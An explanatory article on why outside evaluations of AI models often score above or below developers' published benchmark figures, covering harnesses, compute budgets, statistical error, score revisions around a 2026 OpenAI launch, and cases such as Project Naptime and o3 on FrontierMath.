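# How often do outside tests beat or fall short of AI developers' benchmark scores, and what does selective reporting hide?

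## What does it mean for a developer's score to be too low or too high?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases an AI model, it publishes a table comparing the model's scores with those of older models and rivals. Customers and investors read the table to see who is ahead. The companies also run benchmarks of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs.

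A *developer score* is a benchmark result that the developer measured before release and published with the model. It is a *launch score* if it is meant to show how good the model is, and a *safety-test score* if it is meant to judge risk. After release, research groups, government institutes and firms that build products on the model run the same benchmark on it, and their results are *outside scores*. These often differ from the developer's score. The difference can come from chance, a mistake on either side, or differences between two tests that share a name.

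### What goes into a score

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, is among the simplest benchmarks. Yet Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of new models, compared how four popular software packages put those questions to a model and found four different prompts and three default settings for randomness. More complex benchmarks leave more such choices open. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

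Seven choices matter most, and the footnotes to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, illustrate nearly all of them. One is the version of the model. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, are for the version used by programmers and ChatGPT's work tools, which differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT chat. On two tests, the figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. Safeguards can greatly affect a score. Fable refused most of the questions on three life-science tests, so OpenAI left it out of them.

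The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

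The prompt usually matters less for current models on simple tests, but it can still skew a comparison. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) pointed out that OpenAI had reported 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, after telling the model to reason step by step. GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the method used for the rival models' scores in the same chart.

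A score also depends on the computing budget, which limits how long the model may work, how many steps it may take, and how much it may reason before it answers. The number of attempts allowed per task is set separately and also affects the score. On SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra's success rate was 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% with up to four. Sol's rate rose from 55.9% to 68.7%.

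Test versions also differ. OpenAI's figures for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, cover only the tasks that work without internet access, and for an earlier release the company ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. Finally, the grader can differ. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but HealthBench Professional asks for free-form medical answers, and OpenAI used another AI model, GPT-5.4, to grade those from the Claude models.

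*Elicitation* means choosing such settings so that a model shows what it can do. How far to take it depends on the purpose, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union. An evaluator should hold the settings constant to find out whether a prompt suits one model better than another, but adapt them to the model to find out what it is capable of. Developers tend to use one number in a launch table both to compare models and to show what a model can do.

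### The gap and its margin of error

The *gap* is the outside score minus the developer's score, so it is positive when the outside score is higher. An *exceedance* is a positive gap larger than measurement error, and a *shortfall* is a negative gap larger than measurement error. A smaller gap in either direction is a *match*.

On many benchmarks, the chance error in a score is larger than readers expect. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score, or the typical size of the chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 85% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, this is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points.

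A gap between two scores reflects the error in both. If the developer and the outsider had drawn different questions, the standard error of the gap would be √2 times that of a single score, or about 3.6 points, and the gap would have to reach 7 points to pass the usual 95% test of significance. Using the same questions reduces this error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model giving different answers to the same question. Wang, a researcher at Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions is about that of a single score. By this rule, a 3-point gap at 85% on GPQA Diamond is only 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so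 the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and randomness settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeating a single set-up gave a similar spread.

A smaller gap can also be meaningful when both scores come from the same model on the same questions. The only random error then comes from the model's answers varying between runs, and averaging over sixteen runs cuts that error to a quarter. Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times, according to Epoch AI, so a 3-point gap between two well-averaged scores may be real and a sign that the set-ups differed. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) likewise notes that the simple error formula suits a claim about all questions of a similar kind but overstates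 the error for a claim about one fixed set.

An AI grader has the opposite effect. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the ordinary standard error was 53% to 70% too small in the applications examined, because it did not account for the choice of grading model or the wording of the grader's instructions.

How much a gap between scores means also depends on the number of questions in the test. MMLU has about 16,000, so the standard error at GPT-4o's level is about a quarter of a point. Step-by-step prompting added 1.5 points, which is well beyond that error, even though a gap twice as large means little on GPQA Diamond.

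Readers can seldom do this calculation for a published score. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, notes that evaluators have largely reported scores without error bars, even though the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published difference between two models. OpenAI's table for Astra has no error bars either.

### A score can be reproducible and still too low

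People who call a developer's score wrong may mean that nobody else can reproduce it under the same conditions, or that the model can do better under other conditions. A developer's score is an *undershoot* if it is lower than the model can reach with a stated amount of effort, even if others can reproduce it.

OpenAI's launch post contains an example, and it concerns the company's own model. On a set of 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Sol scored 5.5% at turning the flaws into working attacks. OpenAI explains in a footnote that this figure is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. An outsider who kept the limit would presumably get something near 5.5% and record a match. Yet the score is half of what Sol reached with more room. (On 20 tasks, 6 points is little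 more than one extra success, so the size of this undershoot is itself uncertain.)

A score can be too high and too low at the same time. OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the settings for how much the model reasons. The best of several noisy results tends to overstate the model's true level. If five settings were equally good, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest score would on average be about 3 points too high. The bias is smaller in practice because real settings differ in quality, but an outsider who reran the best-scoring setting should still expect a slightly lower score. The same outsider might score well above the published result with a better harness.

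Evaluators usually check only whether an outside test reproduces the developer's score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to see whether their early results roughly agree with the developer's and to investigate large discrepancies, because the company hosting the model may be running a degraded copy. This is a sensible way to catch faults, but agreement between the scores doesn't show whether the model could do better.

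Showing that a developer's score is too low takes more care. The same guidance tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and to take the final score from questions they set aside. Otherwise, a higher score may come from fitting the prompts and settings to particular questions, and the gain would vanish on new ones.

### Why the undershoot rate needs three conditions

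The *undershoot rate* is the share of developer scores in a stated group that undershoot by more than a stated margin. The level of effort must also be stated because the definition of an undershoot depends on it.

The choice of margin and number of attempts changes how many of three OpenAI scores count as too low: Sol's 5.5% on the Chrome flaws, and the single-attempt SRE-Bench scores of Astra and Sol. With a 5-point margin, one attempt per task and no tight turn limit, one of the three is too low on the published figures. With four attempts, all three are. If the margin is then raised to 10 points, two are. None of these counts is the correct one. Four attempts is a fair standard when the user can tell which attempt worked, as with an attack that either runs or does not, but a poor one when a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

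How often developers' scores are too low depends on which scores are grouped together, because some have no room to rise. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, an older test of the same kind of attack, and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. If a score counts as too low only when an outside test beats it by at least 5 points, neither of these can be too low. A group made up mostly of nearly solved benchmarks will therefore have a low rate of such scores, however carelessly the developers tested. Launch scores and safety-test scores should also be grouped separately, since a developer gains from a high launch score and has less reason to push up a measure of danger. The two categories can overlap, as when OpenAI presents Astra's cybersecurity results both as an achievement and as grounds for stronger safeguards.

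When someone tries to raise a developer's score and gets no gain beyond measurement error, that is a *null result*. It is evidence that the score was not too low, at least for that level of effort, but most such attempts go unreported.

### The developer's number can move

OpenAI changed some of Astra's scores around its launch, whereas the discussion above assumes that a developer's score is fixed. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a Fortune article. OpenAI put the post online shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different figures. The company said it withdrew the post for reasons unrelated to the benchmark numbers. The table combines Forlini's figures with those in the post two days after launch.

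| Figure in the post | Sept. 3, 2:23 p.m. | Sept. 3, about 5:20 p.m. | Sept. 4, evening | Sept. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Sol, recent Chrome flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 (hard mathematics) | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
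| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, harness and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users, and that Sol's 11.5% reflected a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. That does not fit easily with the footnote, in which the company blames a turn limit that it says real customers would not face. Whether 5.5% is lower than what a customer could get from Sol depends on which explanation is right.

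Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the drop to 2% is partly noise. With 500 items, the standard error of a 4.2% rate would be about 0.9 points, so noise could account for some of the drop. With 5,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, and the drop would almost certainly not be noise.

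Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, took a milder view. He told Fortune that the model version, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch, so some updates are no surprise.

There is some support for both readings. TNW judged that the changes were mostly in OpenAI's favor, and the late-afternoon version halved Astra's reported hallucination rate and cut a rival's mathematics score by almost ten points. Noise is a weak explanation for that cut, because OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests itself. But two Claude models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on HealthBench Professional, and within two days every figure in the table had returned to its original value. By September 10, OpenAI had since raised the FrontierMath score of another rival, Claude Fable 5, from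 87.8% to 90.2%.

Chen would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a benchmark number. OpenAI already does something like this in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model's safety, which has a dated change log. The launch post has none, which is a problem for anyone comparing scores. An outsider who measured Sol at 8.5% on the Chrome flaws would have found a gap of plus 3 points against the figure shown in the early afternoon of September 3, and minus 3 against the figure shown three hours later.

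## Where have outsiders beaten a developer's number?

The best-known cases come from safety tests, mostly of hacking and of skill at AI research. In most of them, the model, the test or the scoring rule changed along with the elicitation. People usually quote only the two scores, such as 5% and 100%, and credit the difference to the outsider's better elicitation.

### AI research tasks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

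RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic ran some of these tasks on two of its models and reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the previous model, nicknamed Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The 0.30 gap between the two Sonnet 3.6 scores is ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models.

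This is the closest case here to an outside test plainly beating a developer's score, because the model and the tasks were the same. But Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so different time limits or numbers of attempts might explain part of the gap. There were also only seven tasks, so two of them going from 0 to 1 would raise the average by 0.29, nearly the whole gap. And 0.21 was a comparison figure for an older model, so it was not strictly a developer score.

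Newer models leave much less room for a gap like this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, compiled from METR's public test logs, marks each run as pass or fail and lists Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 0.97.

Google DeepMind raised one of its own scores by even more, with no outsider involved. It first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, allowing one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts per task and got about 0.72.

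Extra attempts can raise a score substantially. If a model has a 15% chance of success on each attempt at any task, and attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.85^k, which reaches 73% with eight attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and a model may fail a hard one the same way every time, so reaching 73% would usually take more than eight attempts.

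Some developers use both rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports its main hacking score as the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, and its programming score as the average success rate of single attempts. OpenAI says it uses the stricter rule for programming because a real engineer has to write a change without seeing the tests it must pass.

### Project Naptime and Meta's hacking tests

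Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) at Meta tested models from several companies on small programs with planted security flaws in *CyberSecEval 2*. They concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt cyberattack or defense. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran two groups of these tests with a new harness called Project Naptime. They reported that the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests.

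OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo achieved the new top scores. Naptime needed models that were good at using tools, and Glazunov and Brand reported results for two from OpenAI and two from Google, but none for Meta's models. The 0.05 was therefore a benchmark author's score for another company's model, run with default settings, and OpenAI had not offered it as a measure of what GPT-4 Turbo could do. Meta later ran tests of this kind on its own Llama 3 405B and reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) that the model beat the comparison models but had no "breakthrough exploitation capabilities".

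Google's test differed from Meta's in several ways. Meta's prompt contained the whole program and asked for a single answer without any reasoning. Naptime let the model reason, gave it tools for reading and running code, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. Google also allowed up to 20 attempts and, on the memory tests, changed the test software to detect crashes more consistently. Glazunov and Brand published enough detail to separate these effects for GPT-4 Turbo. The last column shows their results after they removed an unintended easy solution from some of the memory tests.

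| GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, easy solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Google, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same, with better crash detection, 1 attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (memory tests with better crash detection) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
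| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The harness accounted for most of the improvement on the buffer overflow tests. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.71 with a single attempt, while 20 attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20. A 66-point difference would be far beyond chance even if the set had only 20 programs.

The memory result is weaker than the headline. The 0.24 in the announcement is Mistral Small's score, while GPT-4 Turbo's starting score was 0.16. Better crash detection alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32. With one attempt, the harness then added only 0.04. With 20 attempts, the model scored 0.76 with the harness and 0.42 without it, but removing the easy solution cut the top score to 0.55.

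Glazunov and Brand also reported cases in which Naptime barely helped or slightly lowered scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on the buffer overflow tests with 20 attempts, against 0.19 with Meta's prompt. When given one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse on the memory tests with Naptime than without it. They think a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from so many tools. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model to find and exploit a flaw raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

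They wrote that models needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work, and did not present any of this as a sign of danger. Some of that progress came quickly. By October 2024 the project had become Big Sleep, a collaboration with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) announced that it had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine.

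### A hacking benchmark solved with a different model

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported a similar jump in December 2024 on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 of them, or about 29%. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that their agents solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

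They used OpenAI's models, however, which scored higher to begin with. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks (47%) with a basic harness and one attempt per task. The comparison with DeepMind therefore combines the effects of better elicitation and a better model, and the sets of tasks differ slightly.

Palisade's own baselines are a fairer measure of what elicitation added. GPT-4o solved 26 tasks with the basic harness and one attempt, and 43 with ten attempts. With a better harness and five attempts, it solved 79. The record of 81 came from adding another OpenAI model, o1-preview, to do the planning. So most of GPT-4o's gain came from the better harness, which gave the model more tools and more turns and had it reason before acting. This is strong evidence that a simple set-up can greatly understate a model's ability, but Palisade, not OpenAI, produced the lower number.

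There are two reasons to discount the gain a little. Palisade improved its harness over several weeks while watching its results on these tasks, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new tasks. The model may also have seen some answers in training. When the researchers told it to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right. They thought seven of those were probably easy to guess, but could not rule out contamination. Counting all nine as failures would still leave a score of 72 out of 85, or 85%.

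### XBOW and GPT-5

XBOW, which sells an automated system for finding security holes, made a similar claim more recently. A week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) wrote in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that OpenAI's tests had shown only modest hacking ability and that XBOW's platform had more than doubled performance.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 100 public hacking challenges, with 16 attempts at each, and on five simulated computer networks. It found that the model did about as well as its predecessor, o3, on the challenges and could not break into any of the networks without hints.

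XBOW used its own benchmark and live websites rather than rerunning either test. The lower numbers in its comparisons come from its previous set-up, which combined Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. On the benchmark, the pass rate rose from 55% to 79%, a factor of 1.4. The post doesn't say how many tests the benchmark contains. A 24-point rise would be well beyond chance with 100 tests but borderline with 30. The claim of doubling comes from the live websites, where the system with GPT-5 broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. In a separate comparison, one run with GPT-5 found 70% of the flaws that the old set-up had found, while one run of the old set-up found 23% of those that GPT-5 had found.

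In each comparison XBOW kept its harness and changed the model, so the results show that GPT-5 works better than the Sonnet and Gemini mixture inside XBOW's platform. The post doesn't report results for GPT-5 with and without the platform, so it doesn't show how much the platform adds to GPT-5. XBOW has a commercial interest in crediting its platform, although de Moor and Ziegler say they are not disputing OpenAI's assessment.

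OpenAI's own system card contains better evidence that its tests missed something. OpenAI had asked Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, to test GPT-5 on a different set of challenges. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. o3 had failed several of the challenges that GPT-5 solved. Irregular later described GPT-5 as smarter than earlier models but still not dependable. OpenAI also found that GPT-5's mini version beat the full model on the simulated networks, probably because the full model tended to stop sooner. If so, the full model's score probably understates what it can do.

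OpenAI wrote that its hacking results were probably "lower bounds" and that a better harness could raise them substantially. XBOW's results fit that warning, but they can't show how much OpenAI's score understated the model's ability.

### Larger computing budgets in 2026

The most systematic recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the same models with small and large computing budgets, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models solved about 8% of AISI's private hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

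The gains were larger on long tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models and attacks on two simulated networks, one requiring 32 steps and the other 7. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

AISI has also tried this on public benchmarks, where developers publish their own scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five such benchmarks and added AISI's existing results from two hacking tests. The table gives the budgets for three of the public benchmarks.

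| Benchmark | Tasks used | Typical published budget | AISI's limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 10 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times |

The other two were TerminalBench, with 86 tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, with 100, which both test software work. According to AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two by about 25%. Performance on mathematics and academic questions rose by about 22%. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and least where it gets little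 feedback.

None of these results beats a developer's number, because AISI compares its own scores with each other. Its hacking tasks are mostly private, so developers have no scores on them to beat. It used at most 100 tasks from each public benchmark, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with published ones. It used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each one is worth about 8 percentage points.

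The rules were also more generous than usual. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a question. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Users rarely have a perfect answer-checker, so the runs with feedback show what a model can do in the best case. Repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark, so some of the gain over a published score would come from the extra submissions rather than the extra tokens.

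If a company tests a model on TerminalBench with a typical budget, the score will probably be lower than the model could get with a few more dollars, though this probably isn't true of HealthBench. AISI and Irregular add that METR's results suggest the gains from larger budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

Outside scores can be too low for the same reason. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in one of its regular hacking tests, and acknowledges that this limit and a simple harness understate the models' abilities. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate its preferred measure, the length of task a model can complete reliably. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours of skilled human work to 14.

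Changing the harness can affect a score as much as changing the budget, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines entries on a public SWE-bench leaderboard, where outsiders pair the same models with different harnesses. Among models with at least two harnesses, the median difference between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had nine harnesses, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems.

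Some of that range comes from things other than the choice of harness. In five cases, a team submitted the same harness and model more than once, and the median spread within those five sets of entries was 5.4 points. One team's three entries solved 198, 277 and 314 problems, presumably because it kept improving its software. The model may also have changed, since Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. And the best of nine entries probably benefited from luck. Even so, a score that a developer publishes from one ordinary harness could easily be 10 points lower than what someone else will get.

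### What a survey of published gains can show

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a finished model, including tools, better prompts, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and small amounts of further training. To compare gains on different benchmarks, it estimates how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computing C and then improved matches an unimproved model trained with C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

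Most of the techniques produced a gain of more than 5, and some produced more than 20. The further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. This suggests that a plain model can score far below what it would reach with modest effort.

But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They surveyed published gains, so their results depend on what researchers chose to publish. Researchers seldom publish null results, and the survey could not include unpublished ones. Researchers can also choose the benchmarks on which their technique looks best. Davidson and colleagues discuss this choice of benchmarks, and add that researchers are more likely to compare a technique's gains with those from extra training when the comparison is flattering.

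Two of their examples show how much this matters. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 when people rated how well it followed them, but no gain on many standard language benchmarks. For AlphaCode, a programming system, DeepMind published the effect of every step, which is rare. Six additions to a small version raised its success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, though three of them lowered it slightly. If each addition had been a separate project, perhaps only the other three would have led to papers.

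The survey is good evidence that large gains are possible. It can't show how often attempts to improve a model succeed, or how many developer scores are too low, because it doesn't count failed attempts.

### Sorting the cases

The table groups the cases by what changed between the two scores. When several things changed, it lists the one that most limits the comparison.

| Case | Lower score | Higher score | Same model? | Same test? | Kind of gain |
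|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR against Anthropic, Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Yes | Yes, but settings may differ | Nearly like-for-like |
| Glazunov and Brand, buffer overflow, 1 attempt | 0.05 | 0.71 | Yes | Yes | Like-for-like, but against Meta's score for an OpenAI model |
| Glazunov and Brand, memory corruption, 20 attempts | 0.16 | 0.76 | Yes | Modified | Different test and scoring rule |
| Google DeepMind's recalculation | 0.15 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes | Different scoring rule, no outsider |
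| Turtayev and colleagues against Google DeepMind | 29% | 95% | No | Nearly | Different model |
| de Moor and Ziegler | 55% | 79% | No | Not OpenAI's | Different test |

Strictly speaking, none of these outsiders beat the score that a developer published with its own new model. METR's result comes closest. Naptime's single-attempt result is the best-documented gain from a harness, but the score it beat came from Meta, which had no reason to get the most out of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

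Sorting the six rows matters a great deal for counting how often outsiders beat developers. Counting all six would credit outsiders with a result that DeepMind produced itself, and with two in which the lower score belongs to a different model. The sorting matters less for judging what a model can do. DeepMind's 0.15, for instance, was too low for anyone able to run the model several times and keep the best result, no matter who recalculated it.

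## Which developer claims have outsiders failed to match?

Outsiders have also tested released models and got scores far below those the developer announced. Sometimes the outsider's set-up causes the gap, but in five well-known cases from September 2024 to January 2026, the developer's claim seems to be at least part of the problem. OpenAI and Meta announced scores for model versions they did not release. A coding model from IQuest Lab could look up the answers to its test. The developers of Reflection 70B had a bug in their scoring software, and it remains unclear how Alibaba got its score for Qwen3.

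### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. At the announcement, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every other model scored below 2% on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take a specialist mathematician several hours each. He said o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let it reason at great length. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on April 18.

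A 15-point shortfall is about four standard errors on sets of this size, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, and Epoch's result matches it, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article. The shortfall, which is one of the largest on record for a leading company, exists only relative to the higher figure that Chen quoted.

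Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference between OpenAI's o3 score and Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more compute, or the different set of problems may have affected the score. OpenAI tested o3 on a November 2024 version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch used a February 2025 version with 290.

The change in problems probably can't explain the gap alone. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, while 10% of 290 is 29. If the larger set contained all of the smaller one, a model that solved those 45 would score at least 15.5% (45/290), even if it failed every added problem. Epoch had removed ten problems from the larger set to publish them. If all ten were among the 45, the minimum would drop to 12% (35/290). That is close to Epoch's result, but it requires the extreme assumptions that the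 model had solved all ten removed problems and failed every added one.

A larger computing budget is a better explanation, and there is some evidence for it from o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in January 2025. OpenAI had published two very different FrontierMath scores for this model too, the higher of them 32%. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, wrote that Epoch's own test of o3-mini on its high setting gave 11%, and that he was "pretty sure" the public had no way to reach the higher level. Since o3-mini was already on sale, a switch to a different model is a less likely explanation here. Glazer had also seen the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and in it the model caught its own mistakes and backtracked until it settled on an approach.

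Epoch AI's token limit may also have widened the gap by lowering o3's score in its test. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to 1 million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out. Its test of o3 seven months earlier presumably allowed about 100,000.

Some people suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on FrontierMath's answers. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI did not disclose this until after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI owns the 300 core problems and can see the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch holds back. This access makes training on the answers possible, but that explanation doesn't fit the scores very well. A model that had memorized solutions would not need an unusually large computing budget to repeat them, yet OpenAI's lower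 figure was about 10%.

Both sides' scores also come from a flawed test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 300 core problems, Epoch corrected 123 and removed 5. The published scores don't show how many correct answers the old version marked wrong, or whether the errors affected the two runs equally.

### How the released o3 differed from the preview

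Stronger evidence that the model itself had changed comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize tested the preview of o3 in December 2024 (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*) and the released version in April 2025 (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025), both times on a set of 100 tasks that it does not publish.

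| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | Within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit | 76% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 172 times as much computing | 88% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | High reasoning | No valid score |

With medium reasoning, the released model answered 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If it had answered those seven correctly, it would have scored 60%, 16 points below the preview's lower score. With high reasoning, it answered 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left this run off its leaderboard because the tasks the model finished first were the easier ones.

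OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. Unlike the preview, it could take in images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less computing power available. OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but had not trained the released model directly on it. So the drop from 76% to 53% has at least three causes, and part of the preview's lead may have come from training on similar puzzles.

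Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave much the same account in a livestream shortly before Epoch published. According to BusinessGhana, Zhou said the company had optimized the released version for speed and real-world use, which could cause benchmark "disparities" with the December demonstration. OpenAI still thought the released version was a much better model.

This mostly resolves the dispute. OpenAI's lower figure matches Epoch's result for an ordinary run of o3, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model it released was different from the one it demonstrated. It is still not known exactly how OpenAI got the 25%. If both December figures came from the same model, the lower one understated the preview's ability, because with enough computing it could solve more than twice as many problems. A customer would consider the 25% inflated, but anyone worried about what OpenAI could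 do internally would have been right to take it seriously.

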